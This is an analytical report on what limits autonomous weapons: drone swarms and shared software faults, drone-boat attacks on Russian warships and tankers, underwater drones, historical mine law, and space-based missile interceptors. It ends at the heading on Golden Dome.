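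Trials of real swarms have involved fewer drones. In a 2016 test over California, the US Department of Defense released 103 small unarmed drones that made decisions collectively. Kallenborn also mentions a Chinese test with 119 fixed-wing drones and an American one with four boats. A test over an empty range leaves out much of what makes combat difficult, such as jamming, losses and an enemy who tries to mislead the software.

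Reports of swarms in combat describe even smaller groups or different tasks. Viveros Álvarez calls Israel the first country to use a swarm openly, in May 2021, when drones located Hamas fighters and passed their positions to missile units on the ground. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian troops were using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate attacks, usually with about three drones. The seven V2Us that circled together over Velykyi Burluk may have been another swarm.

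Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the drones in Ukraine were mostly under remote control and "not really working cooperatively in any way". He expects large-scale swarming to develop over the next several decades. Governments are trying to speed this up. Britain, for example, has signed an agreement with Ukraine to use battlefield data to develop AI swarms.

Swarms are hard to enlarge partly because their drones must communicate. If every drone exchanged messages with every other, ten drones would need 45 links and 1,000 drones would need 499,500. If each drone instead communicates only with its six nearest neighbours, 1,000 drones need about 3,000 links, but information takes longer to cross the swarm. An enemy can also jam these links, which drones sent en masse without coordinating with each other do not have.

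A swarm that loses its links may still do much of the damage it would have done with them. In the earlier example, ten weapons that picked their targets at random destroyed about 6.5 of ten tanks on average, and twenty would destroy about 8.8. An attacker with plenty of drones can therefore make up for poor coordination by sending more. Coordination matters more against strong defences, where timing and the division of tasks affect how many drones get through.

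The word "swarm" may therefore be misleading in discussions of mass harm. Large numbers of autonomous drones that never communicate could meet most of Kallenborn's conditions, and he extends his conclusion to any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties.

### One fault in every drone

Communication between drones can spread mistakes as well as useful information. Kallenborn imagines a drone that mistakes civilian vehicles for military transports and signals to the others that these vehicles are acceptable targets. In a similar example from Viveros Álvarez, one drone's mistake about a school bus leads the rest of the swarm to attack other school buses.

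Drones that run the same software can all make the same mistake, even if they don't communicate. Suppose that 1,000 drones each have a 1% chance of attacking a wrong target. If their errors are independent, about ten drones will attack wrong targets in a typical attack, and very rarely more than 20. If all the errors come from one shared fault, all 1,000 drones will attack wrong targets in one attack out of 100, and none will in the other 99. The average is ten in both cases, but a short series of trials would probably miss the shared fault.

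Shared faults also limit how much reliability an army gains by sending more weapons. Russell says that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, because the army can send three instead of one. If the failures are independent, at least one of the three works 99.2% of the time. If the three always fail together, for example because the same decoy fools their software, the figure stays at 80%.

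For the same reason, a defender who finds one weakness may be able to stop most of a swarm. Attackers can reduce this risk by using several kinds of software, but this requires more development and makes coordination harder. Shared faults limit how much destruction an attacker can count on, but they also increase the harm a swarm can do by accident.

### Does engineering still hold such weapons back?

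In July 2026 Choussat argued that engineering holds back the use of drones for mass killing less than ethics and "military opportunity cost" do, the latter meaning that armies have better uses for their drones. He adds that an attacker willing to kill anyone avoids the hardest problems of target recognition. He thinks most states have little reason to build weapons for killing civilians indiscriminately, because such weapons are little use against an army. But he warns that some states might want them as a threat if prices fall.

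Readers who commented on his article raised several objections:

- Anyone who wants to kill indiscriminately already has simpler and cheaper means, so autonomy adds little. The hard problem of recognition remains for everyone else.
- Writing reliable software takes long testing and skilled engineers, even if the parts are easy to buy.
- Building and moving a large force of drones would be difficult to hide from intelligence services and border controls.
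- A weak state might want such drones mainly to deter an invasion, as other states use nuclear weapons, and might never launch them.

Choussat replied that small drones could threaten far more people than the same weight of ordinary munitions, which would make them attractive as a threat. He also expects that once large armies mass-produce autonomous drones, there will be enough for some to reach other groups.

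His claim about engineering goes further than his evidence. He infers that a complete weapon is nearly possible because the separate technologies already work, but he describes no test in which they worked together. The Zaporizhzhia drone, which apparently had to choose its exact target in a city, struck a wall. That was one cheap drone, and better ones may already exist, but the crash suggests that combining the technologies is still hard.

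Opportunity cost also differs from moral restraint as a reason for not building a weapon. If engineers make drones cheap enough, a government that had better uses for its money may decide to build them, while one that refuses to massacre civilians may go on refusing. Either government would still need time to build the weapons after changing its mind, probably months or years.

### A major state, a smaller state and a non-state group

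For a major state such as the United States or China, restraint is the main limit on the destruction it causes. Both have nuclear weapons that could kill many more people than any swarm so far, so more drones would add relatively little to their destructive capacity. Choosing to use the weapons they already have would increase the destruction far more. Russia's war in Ukraine is a partial exception, because Russia already attacks cities with up to several hundred long-range drones a night. In that campaign, air defences probably prevent more damage than Russian restraint does, at least while Russia does not use nuclear weapons.

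A smaller state without nuclear weapons has more to gain from drones. Choussat expects what he calls rogue states to benefit most, since a threat to a city might deter a stronger enemy. But a stronger enemy is also likely to have good defences, so Kallenborn's doubts about reliability apply here. The UAE reported stopping 94% of Iran's drones in the first days of the war. If all of them had got through, about 17 times as many would have arrived. Doubling the number launched would only have doubled the arrivals, unless it overwhelmed the defences. The share of drones that got through therefore limited the attack more than the number launched. Against a poor neighbour with few defences, the main limit would more likely be the supply of drones, which depends on money and imported parts.

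Non-state groups have launched far fewer drones. Kallenborn reports that Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month of the battle for Mosul, three to four a day, while it still held much of the city. In January 2018, 13 improvised drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all. A rebel group claimed to have destroyed a missile launcher worth about $400 million, but Kallenborn found no independent evidence of this. As of 2020, he knew of no non-state group that had developed a true swarm, and he had found no commercial software for one.

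Such a group is limited mainly by how many weapons it can obtain, hide and launch. Even if all 13 drones in Syria had reached their targets and worked, they would have made only 13 attacks. Autonomy would let a small group launch more drones without training more pilots, but it would not supply the drones, the explosives or a safe place to prepare them. A friendly government could supply all three. The group would then be limited largely by that government's restraint, and it could become far more dangerous without any advance in technology.

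## What limits unmanned weapons at sea?

With support from Iran's government, the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, have attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea using drone boats. These boats travel on the surface without a crew. One can carry 300 kg of explosive, as much as a hundred small attack drones combined, and a single hit can stop a tanker loaded with 100,000 tonnes of oil.

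Every term in the formula for expected targets destroyed is different at sea. Attackers launch fewer weapons than on land because each one costs more. David Jeans of Reuters reported in 2025 that Ukraine's drone boats cost close to $250,000 each, about 500 times as much as a front-line FPV drone.

Weapons at sea also have to travel farther than those on land, with no hills or trees to hide behind. A drone boat cruising at 40 km/h takes 20 hours to cover 800 km. Its low hull makes it harder to detect. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water first detects an object half a metre high at about 21 km, and waves may hide the boat for longer. At a sprint of 75 km/h, the boat covers 21 km in 17 minutes.

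A moving ship is hard to find. A ship travelling at 15 knots (28 km/h) could be anywhere within 278 km of where it was last seen ten hours earlier, an area about the size of the United Kingdom. A drone boat with a camera two metres above the water can see the top of a 20-metre-high ship from about 21 km away in clear weather. The boat would need about six days to search the area, and the ship would keep moving during that time. Better recognition software helps little if the boat is too far away to see the ship. An attacker needs aircraft, satellites or informants to find the ship first, unless it attacks ships in port.

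Heavier warheads do more damage per hit, but internal walls divide a ship's hull into compartments, so one hole may flood only part of the ship. Wrong targets are also common, because warships share the water with fishing boats and merchant ships from countries that have no part in the war.

### Ukraine's drone boats and the Black Sea Fleet

Ukraine began attacking Russia's Black Sea Fleet with drone boats in 2022, when it had almost no large warships. The table lists some of the better-documented attacks on the fleet's ships.

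| Date | Ship | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ivan Khurs, intelligence ship | Returned to port; Russia said it had destroyed all three boats |
| August 2023 | Olenegorsky Gornyak, landing ship | Badly damaged, but stayed afloat |
| February 2024 | Ivanovets, missile corvette | Sank |
| February 2024 | Caesar Kunikov, landing ship | Sank |
| March 2024 | Sergei Kotov, patrol ship | Sank, after surviving earlier attacks |
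| November 2026 | Merkury, corvette | Capsized in the Libyan port of Benghazi |

Failed attacks are probably more common than this list suggests. Ukraine publishes video of its successes and has little reason to publicise boats that sank on the way. Russia has the opposite incentive, so neither side's reports give a reliable figure for the share of boats that reach their targets.

Drone boats sank far less than the third of the Black Sea Fleet that Russia is often said to have lost. That figure comes from February 2024, when Ukraine's armed forces said they had disabled about a third of the fleet's warships, 24 ships and a submarine. It is plausible as a count of ships sunk or damaged by all weapons, but Russia could repair some of the damaged ships, and missiles did much of the damage, including sinking the flagship Moskva in 2022. When Ukraine made the claim, drone boats had sunk only one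 large warship, the Ivanovets, and at least two small landing craft. They sank two more large warships within a month, bringing the total to three, or about 4% of a fleet of 75.

Besides sinking ships, the boats led Russia to largely abandon its main base at Sevastopol and move the fleet to Novorossiysk, farther from Ukraine, as The Maritime Executive's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Russian Patrol Boats and Maritime Patrol Aircraft* (2026) describes. The fleet's ships and submarines can no longer safely approach Ukraine's coast, but they can still launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities from the eastern Black Sea. Jeans's claim that the boats have "effectively neutralized" the fleet therefore goes too far.

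Russia also put floating barriers across harbour entrances and sent helicopters and patrol aircraft to hunt the boats. Ukraine responded by arming some boats with anti-aircraft missiles. Ukraine says one of these boats shot down a Russian helicopter in December 2024 and others shot down two Su-30 fighters in May 2025. It has also used flying drones against Russia's few Be-12 patrol aircraft, which can detect both boats and underwater drones. According to The Maritime Executive, Ukraine destroyed two Be-12s in September 2025 and hit two more at a repair plant in February 2026, though it was unclear whether those two could still fly.

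The attack on the Merkury on 22 November 2026 shows how far the boats can now reach. The corvette was about 104 metres long and entered service in 2023. FBC News' *Ukraine sinks Russian warship in Libya as conflict spreads beyond Europe* reports that Ukraine's security service launched the boats from a "mother ship" in the region. A mother ship gets around the boats' limited range by carrying them most of the way, as carrier drones do for FPVs.

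Accounts differ on how many boats got through. President Zelensky said Ukraine had used seven, and that one had struck a cargo ship. The Insider's *Russian and Libyan nationals killed in drone attack on Russian Navy corvette* relays an Associated Press report, based on two Libyan military sources, that two boats hit the Merkury and the defenders destroyed at least four. These accounts are consistent if the defenders destroyed exactly four boats, in which case three of the seven (43%) reached a target area. But IBTimes UK's *Putin's Warship Sinks After Suspected Ukrainian Drone Strike* cites military sources who said Libyan forces had intercepted more than 20 boats that evening. If they were right and only three boats got through, at most about one in eight did.

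People steered most of the boats in this campaign, using video sent over a satellite link. Jeans describes Ukraine's drone boats as "primarily remote-controlled", without the independence from human command that the US Navy wants for its own. The sinkings are good evidence of what a heavy warhead can do at the waterline, but they provide little evidence about whether a boat could find and choose a warship by itself.

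### Tankers and neutral ships

In late 2025 Ukraine began using drone boats against tankers that carry Russian oil in breach of Western sanctions. The Greek news site Dnews reports that the boats hit two tankers, the Kairos and the Virat, off Turkey in November. All 25 people evacuated from the burning Kairos were well, and nobody on the Virat was hurt. Ynet's *Ukraine hits another Russian fleet oil tanker with naval drones* describes a third attack, which disabled the tanker Dashan in December. It also reports Ukraine's claim that an upgraded Sea Baby drone boat can travel 1,500 km and carry up to 2,000 kg, more than twice the load of earlier versions.

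The Kairos and the Virat were on their way to collect oil, so their cargo tanks were empty. Ukraine may have chosen empty ships to avoid a spill, or it may simply have attacked ships going to Russia. If a boat with the same size of warhead broke open a full tanker, the oil could harm a long stretch of coast.

Drone boats appeared in the Gulf in the first days of the 2026 war with Iran. *Sea drones target oil tankers in the Middle East*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes an attack off Oman on 1 March in which a drone boat hit the tanker MKD Vyom just above the waterline and set fire to its engine room. One sailor died. Days later, a boat hit the Sonangol Namibe at anchor near an Iraqi port, and its crew of 23 escaped unharmed. Analysts suspected Iran, but Reuters could not establish who was responsible.

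None of these five tankers is known to have sunk. Two hits sank the Merkury, but large tankers are much bigger and have many separate tanks. An attacker that wants to stop oil exports may not need to sink a tanker, because one with a wrecked engine room can't transport oil until it is repaired.

Fear of attack can keep even more ships from sailing. Before the war, about 125 large commercial ships a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Gulf. By September 2026 traffic had fallen by more than 90%, to single digits, according to Outlook India's *IRGC Attacks US Unmanned Vessel In Hormuz; Two Ships Hit*. Drone boats and mines caused only part of the drop. Iran has also used missiles and flying drones, and the United States has blockaded Iranian ports. An aerial drone struck one of three tankers attacked near the strait in July, according to Schuler's *Drone Attack Reported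 in Third Strike on Tankers Near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Still, counting only the ships destroyed misses most of the economic damage, because it leaves out the ships that stay in port.

It can be hard to establish which ship an attacker hit, let alone whether it was a lawful target. Zelensky identified the cargo ship at Benghazi as the Angara, which he said had carried Russian weapons. According to The Insider, analysts of satellite images thought the drone boat had struck a pier beside another ship, the Anastasiia. IBTimes UK reports that a drone boat hit a Maltese-flagged merchant ship off the port and injured members of its crew. A ship's flag does not establish whether it is a lawful target, because owners often register ships in countries they have no other connection to, and a neutral ship can carry weapons for one side hidden from any camera.

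### Radio, sound and navigation under water

An underwater drone is harder to detect than a drone boat, but its operator can barely communicate with it. Salt water conducts electricity, so a radio wave passing through it loses energy to electric currents. At the lower radio frequencies, the depth at which the signal's strength falls to 37% is roughly:

**depth in metres = 250 / √(frequency in hertz)**

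A one-megahertz radio signal loses about 63% of its amplitude in 25 cm of seawater. Satellite links and satellite navigation use much higher frequencies, which penetrate only about a centimetre. A signal at 76 hertz loses the same proportion over about 29 metres, and the US Navy once used that frequency to call its submarines. The transmitter needed antennas many kilometres long and took minutes to send a few letters. The submarines could not reply the same way.

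Sound travels much farther through water than radio does, but only at about 1,500 metres per second. Over 10 km, a message and an immediate reply take about 13 seconds, during which a ship at 15 knots moves about 100 metres. Sound also carries little data. Over a 10 km link carrying 1,000 bits per second, for example, a 100-character message takes less than a second to send, excluding travel time. A 100-kilobyte photograph takes more than 13 minutes, during which the ship moves about 6 km. Echoes from the surface and seabed can garble the signal, and an enemy can hear it.

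A human can therefore approve an attack on a moored ship if the drone has time to send a picture and wait for a reply. For a moving ship, the operator could only approve the attack based on a short description from the drone's software. The drone could raise an antenna above the surface, but this would make it easier to detect. Some torpedoes avoid the problem by trailing a wire back to the submarine that fired them, but the wire limits their range and can break. These problems give designers a strong reason to let an underwater weapon attack without human approval.

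Autonomy does not solve the problem of energy. A petrol engine needs air, so most underwater drones run on batteries. Drag rises steeply with speed, and the energy needed to push a drone through each kilometre of water grows roughly with the square of its speed:

**energy per kilometre ∝ speed²**

A battery-powered drone that could travel 800 km at 5 km/h could travel only 200 km at 10 km/h, ignoring the power its electronics use. A merchant ship moving at 28 km/h would soon outrun it, so the drone has to wait on a ship's route or attack a stationary ship. Russia's Poseidon torpedo doesn't have this battery limit because it is nuclear-powered.

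A submerged drone cannot receive satellite signals. It can estimate its position from its speed and direction, but small errors accumulate as it travels. If the error is 0.5% of the distance travelled, the drone will be a kilometre off after 200 km, which is enough to miss a harbour entrance. Surface ships had similar trouble in the First World War, when most could not fix their position to within five nautical miles after eight hours out of sight of land (Goldrick, 2018, *Anti-access for Sea Control*).

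A drone that reaches the right harbour still has to identify a ship. In murky water, a camera's range may be only a few metres. Sonar, which uses echoes to locate objects, gives a rough shape at longer range. Propeller noise can reveal a ship's type, but not when the ship is moored and its propeller is still.

In December 2025, Ukraine claimed the first successful attack by an underwater drone on a submarine. Its security service said a drone called the Sub Sea Baby had crippled a Russian submarine in port at Novorossiysk. Russia denied that the submarine was damaged. Ukraine's video shows a large explosion near the stern, and satellite images show damage to the quay, but neither proves that the submarine could no longer sail. The submarine was moored, which made it much easier to find and reach than one at sea, and the available evidence doesn't show how much the drone decided by itself.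 The Maritime Executive says Ukraine is moving to underwater drones for its most important missions, probably because Russia has so few aircraft that can find them.

### The US Navy's collisions and current programmes

The US Navy wants boats that can move in swarms without human command. In a test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and a second hit it while officials were still trying to fix the software. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat approached at high speed, hit a wave and rode up. According to Jeans, it flew over the stalled boat's deck and fell back into the water.

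Weeks earlier, a BlackSea drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical care. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents were caused by human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. Each boat could have worked well in its maker's tests and still failed when the navy combined its systems with the external software.

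After the collision, the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. The navy had already dismissed the admiral who led its drone-boat office, and officials were reviewing the office and might restructure or close it. But funding for the boats was still growing. Congress had just approved almost $5 billion for autonomous vessels, BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month, and the navy was inviting bids for larger vessels that could carry weapons.

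By 2026 the US Navy was using sea drones in a war, though mainly for support, and reports of their use don't show that its boats can now attack in a swarm. Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026) reports that the drones helped clear mines and that one helped rescue the two-person crew of a helicopter shot down near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran captured an American underwater drone, a Dive-LD, in September and may try to copy it. Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026) says Iran also claimed that month to have hit a Saildrone, an unmanned American surveillance vessel.

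These accidents matter less for other countries' attack boats. A navy that wants to keep expensive drone boats near its own crews for years needs them to avoid collisions. A $250,000 boat on a one-way attack only has to work once, and a remote pilot can deal with many of the unexpected situations that software handles badly. The US Navy's boats cost up to a few million dollars each, partly because it wants them to do more without people, and the higher price may leave it with fewer to launch.

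### Mines, torpedoes and the 1907 Hague Convention

Long before drone boats existed, states tried to build limits into weapons that no one could recall. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines broke loose from their moorings and destroyed neutral merchant ships. Some major navies then wanted to ban unanchored mines, but Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014) explains that weaker navies wanted to keep them, partly to stop a stronger enemy from chasing their ships.

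The compromise was the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Under its first article:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its target.

The one-hour limit gave a fleeing warship time to escape while reducing the danger to everyone else. Designers could use the pull of an anchored mine's mooring cable to keep its firing mechanism armed, so that the mine would disarm if the cable broke. These rules limit how long and where a mine is dangerous, but they do not require it to distinguish a warship from a fishing boat.

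The convention also forbade laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping commercial shipping. A government could avoid that ban by claiming a second purpose. Countries whose mines did not yet meet the technical rules had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention applied only if every country in a war had joined it. Russia had not, so the convention did not formally bind any country in the First World War.

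Germany laid a minefield in the North Sea on the first day of its war with Britain, and the mines sank the British cruiser Amphion the next day. In a note to the American government on 11 August 1914, reprinted in *papers relating to maritime danger zones*, Britain claimed the right to respond with "similar measures". Goldrick says that the British navy at first avoided laying mines where neutral ships were likely to hit them, because the blockade of Germany had already angered neutral countries. Britain later mined the waters off Germany's North Sea coast heavily, but it published the danger area and changed the boundary slightly after Dutch and Danish protests.

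Many mines broke loose. *Peril from Drifting Mines* (1917), an article in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, gives a Dutch count of 918 mines washed ashore in the Netherlands: 484 British, 58 French, 175 German and 201 unidentified. The article assumes that the unidentified mines were German and that most German mines were still live, but wartime writers on the Allied side had a motive to believe this. The Dutch did not publish how many were live, so the count shows that mooring cables often failed but doesn't show how often the safety devices failed.

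Some of those devices did fail. The British fitted certain mines with plugs meant to dissolve after 38 days and let the mine sink, so that their own ships could use the area again. Goldrick found that the plugs were unreliable, and the British feared that an old mine had hit at least one of their own minelayers. Even a government that sincerely chooses restraint can cause the harm it meant to avoid if the mechanism it relies on fails.

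The 1907 rules did not cover newer technology such as the magnetic mines that Germany began laying off Britain in 1939. These mines rested on the seabed and exploded when a steel hull disturbed the magnetic field around them. The convention covered only mines that explode on contact, and its rule on mines that break loose from their moorings could not apply to mines on the seabed. In November 1939, mines off the English coast sank the Simon Bolivar, a liner from the still-neutral Netherlands, and killed dozens of people. Levie (1972) concludes in *Mine Warfare and International Law* that the mining campaigns of both world wars showed how inadequate the rules were.

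The torpedo rule was easier to follow because a torpedo that sinks at the end of its run endangers nobody on the surface. Navies also benefit from avoiding stray torpedoes, which can hit the vessel that fired them. In 1944 the American submarine Tang sank after one of its own torpedoes circled back and hit it.

The rule is harder to apply to homing torpedoes, which Germany and the United States introduced in 1943 to steer towards the noise of a ship's propeller. They could also steer towards the submarine that had fired them, so German submarines had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing. A modern homing torpedo that misses may turn round and search again, so it is hard to say when it has "missed its mark" in the convention's sense.

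Some modern mines release a torpedo or rocket when their sensors detect a particular kind of target. The lawyers at the Chatham House workshop concluded that a mine that can tell targets apart does not have to switch off when it breaks loose, as long as it is programmed to attack only lawful targets. Such a mine would rely on software that may make mistakes instead of a simple safety switch. A drifting mine also leaves the waters it was programmed for and can end up among ships it may not have been tested on.

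Built-in limits on mines have worked better when they also served the side that laid them. The United States mined North Vietnamese ports in 1972 with mines set to destroy or disable themselves. When it cleared the ports the next year under a peace agreement, most of the mines were already harmless. But many mines from the Korean War of 1950–53 broke loose without becoming harmless, and some reached the coast of British Columbia, according to *Naval Anti-ship Mines* on Nauticapedia, a Canadian maritime history site.

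A safety device, like a limit in software, lasts only as long as the people who order the weapon want it. It also does little to reduce destructive capacity. A mine that becomes harmless after breaking loose is as dangerous to ships as a mine without that device while it is still moored.

### Which limit binds at sea?

The main limit on the destruction naval mines cause is usually how few ships come near each one. Britain laid 15,686 mines in 1917, mostly off Germany's North Sea coast, where Germany lost 33 surface vessels and at least six submarines that year. Even if mines caused all those losses, Britain laid about 400 for each vessel sunk. Bigger charges would have added little to the losses. Germany still had to use warships and crews to clear safe channels, much as a few suspected mines can delay shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

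The main limit on underwater drones is probably the difficulty of finding and reaching a moving ship. Better batteries or larger warheads would not help much if the drone had no recent information about the ship's position. Software could help the drone search, but its operator would still struggle to send it new information.

The damage drone boats can do to warships appears to be limited mainly by the share that get through. Two hits were enough to sink the Merkury, so heavier warheads would add little against ships of that size. Russia's barriers, guns and aircraft stop many boats, and its retreat from Sevastopol makes them travel farther. These technical limits keep changing, as air defences do.

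Merchant ships have much weaker defences than warships, and most broadcast their positions to avoid collisions. Suppose a state has 100 drone boats. If 20% reach warships and each warship takes two hits to sink, they sink at most ten. If 80% reach merchant ships and one hit disables each, they could disable 80. A state that could attack neutral trade but doesn't is therefore limited by its own restraint, which depends partly on concern for sailors and partly on fear of how neutral countries would respond.

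Iran has shown less of this restraint. In September 2026 it said it had attacked ten ships after the United States struck five Iranian tankers. American forces try to stop its boats before they can attack or lay mines, and Newsweek reports that on 29 November they struck one suspected of minelaying. Iran may also be running short of targets, because fewer than ten large ships a day pass through the strait. Doubling its drone boats would not double the number of ships it could hit.

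## What limits autonomous weapons in space?

A satellite is much easier to find than a ship. Gravity sets its path, it has nothing to hide behind, and anyone with good tracking data can calculate roughly where it will be tomorrow. It is also fragile, because engineers keep satellites light, and most solid objects bigger than a marble would cripple it at orbital speed. Getting a weapon to a satellite is harder than finding it or destroying it on impact, and the wreckage may later strike the attacker's own satellites.

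### Speed and fuel

An object in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, moves at about 7.5 km/s. Each kilogram of it carries this much energy:

**½ × 1 kg × (7,500 m/s)² ≈ 28 million joules**

A kilogram of material in low Earth orbit has nearly seven times the energy of a kilogram of TNT, so an anti-satellite weapon needs no explosive. The damage in a collision depends on the objects' relative speed. Satellites following one another along the same orbit have almost no relative speed, but satellites on crossing paths can collide at a speed higher than the orbital speed of either. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, calculate a typical relative speed of about 10 km/s for objects 550 km up. A 100-gram bolt at that speed has as much energy as 1.2 kg of TNT.

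A rocket must first accelerate a weapon to orbital speed. SpaceX's Falcon 9 weighs about 550 tonnes at lift-off and can carry at most 23 tonnes to low orbit, or about 4% of that weight.

Once in orbit, a weapon cannot bank like an aircraft, because it has no air to push against. To tilt its orbit, it must use an engine to change the direction of its motion:

**speed change = 2 × orbital speed × sin(angle / 2)**

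A 30-degree turn at 7.5 km/s needs a speed change of about 3.9 km/s, more than half the speed the craft already has. The fuel this takes depends on how fast the engine expels its exhaust:

**fuel as a share of starting mass = 1 − e^(−speed change / exhaust speed)**

With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, typical of a satellite's chemical engine, the fuel for one turn would make up about 73% of the starting mass. The fuel for two turns would make up more than 92%.

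Methods that use less propellant are slow. Electric thrusters need much less because they expel their exhaust several times faster than chemical rockets, but they push very weakly. A thruster with a force of 0.1 newtons, about the weight of two sheets of A4 paper, would need most of a year to turn the orbit of a 500 kg satellite by 30 degrees. A satellite can also drop to a lower orbit and wait, because Earth's bulge at the equator swings low orbits around the planet faster than high ones. Dropping from 550 km to 350 km and climbing back takes chemical propellant equal to about 7% of the satellite's mass, but swinging the orbit by 30 degrees this way takes about two months and does not change its tilt to the equator.

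A missile launched from the ground never enters orbit, so it doesn't need fuel to turn from one orbit to another. It only has to climb into a satellite's path, and the satellite's own speed supplies most of the energy of the collision.

Refuelling a satellite in orbit could let it turn more often, although each turn would still require the same change in speed. The *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), by the Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that tracks anti-satellite weapons, examines what was probably a Chinese refuelling experiment in late 2025. The tanker would have to match the satellite's orbit before refuelling it.

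### What satellites already do by themselves

Avoiding collisions is the most common autonomous task in orbit. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) describes how Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, does this. The system uses tracking data to forecast which objects will pass close to each satellite, estimates the probability of a collision, and moves the satellite if that probability exceeds a threshold. The paper gives Starlink's threshold as 1 in 100,000; NASA's is 1 in 10,000. Most operators used to plan such manoeuvres by hand from a control centre.

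Starlink's satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). With about 10,000 satellites, that is one manoeuvre per satellite about every ten days. The total is not a count of near misses, because SpaceX has tightened its threshold over the years and satellites now move to avoid risks that would not have triggered a manoeuvre before (Hyman, *Our increasingly cluttered skies*).

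Satellites also approach one another on purpose, to inspect, refuel or repair. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* describes increasingly sophisticated approaches by Chinese satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite takes a day to circle the Earth. The Secure World Foundation says more countries want "bodyguard" satellites to protect their other spacecraft. A satellite that can get close enough to inspect another could also damage it, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is there to inspect or attack until it attacks.

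A person can supervise a slow approach in geosynchronous orbit instead of leaving it to software, because a radio signal takes only about a quarter of a second to get there and back. In low orbit, a single ground station can contact a satellite for only about ten minutes at a time, so operators have more reason to let the satellite act alone unless other satellites relay its signals.

No public evidence shows that a satellite has ever selected and attacked another by itself. The Secure World Foundation examined 13 countries and found that armed forces had used only non-destructive means, such as jamming, against satellites in active conflicts. Its information stops on 28 February 2026, the day the war with Iran began, so the finding does not cover that war. In CSIS's yearly review, *Space Threat Assessment 2025*, Swope, Bingen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the previous year seemed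 at first glance to have brought few headline-grabbing developments. In *The Counterspace Surge* (2026), Samson and Brett, who edited the Secure World Foundation's report, describe a busier year and note that the report's latest edition grew by 90 pages. The added pages show more research and interest, but not necessarily more weapons in service.

China, India, Russia and the United States have all destroyed satellites of their own, mostly with missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. These were tests, except for a 2008 American strike that the US government called a safety measure. Such a missile covers several kilometres in its last second, too fast for a person to steer, so it guides itself. It is still semi-autonomous, because people choose the satellite beforehand.

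### Why most interceptors are out of position

Space-based interceptors would probably be the first weapons in orbit to depend on autonomy. Satellites would launch them at long-range missiles during the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when a missile's engines are still burning. The missile is easy to see then and has not yet released its warheads or most of its decoys.

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 95 minutes and can't stay above a launch site. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates the timing for intercepting the Hwasong-15, a North Korean missile that burns liquid fuel for 289 seconds. Sensors detect the launch after 45 seconds and need another 20 to work out where the missile is going. The interceptor then has 220 seconds to hit it, enough time to travel about 1,000 km.

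A circle with that radius covers about 3.1 million square kilometres. Interceptors whose orbits reach 45 degrees north and south pass over about 360 million square kilometres, so on average fewer than one in 100 is in range, or three or four out of 400. The society estimates that a defence would need at least 400 to stop one Hwasong-15, because the attacker chooses when to launch and the defence must have an interceptor in range even when the fewest are overhead.

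North Korea's Hwasong-18 is harder to stop because it burns solid fuel for only about 170 seconds. The table gives the society's estimates for different numbers of missiles launched almost together.

| Missiles launched | Interceptors, firing at once | Interceptors, with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
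| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The last column shows the effect of requiring human approval. Against a Hwasong-18, an interceptor has at most 120 seconds to reach its target, and waiting 30 seconds for a person to decide leaves it 90. The area an interceptor can cover shrinks with the square of its reach, so the defence needs more than twice as many. Against ten such missiles, that means 20,000 extra interceptors. A government could still require human approval, but it would be under great pressure to let software fire on its own, and the software might mistake a satellite launch for an attack.

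These estimates are optimistic because they assume that every interceptor works, that North Korea uses no decoys or other countermeasures, and that the defence does not try to protect Alaska or some northern cities. But the society says a better choice of orbits could reduce the numbers, perhaps by as much as half.

Cost also favours the attacker. The society estimates that 5,500 interceptors would cost $100–180 billion, based on older official cost estimates. North Korea could add a missile for about $20 million, and the defence would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much to counter it. Commercial launches have become far cheaper, which might cut the cost of a constellation by a factor of ten or more, but the defence would still pay about 100 times as much as the attacker for each extra missile.

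Engineers also disagree about how heavy each interceptor must be. The society assumes about 600 kg, including the equipment that keeps it working in orbit. *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*, a newsletter by defensehub that summarises another study, gives a figure of several thousand kilograms for a satellite that can provide continuous cover against modern solid-fuel missiles, because of the propellant it needs. If the higher figure is right, the extra weight will offset some of the savings from a lower launch price per kilogram.

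### Golden Dome

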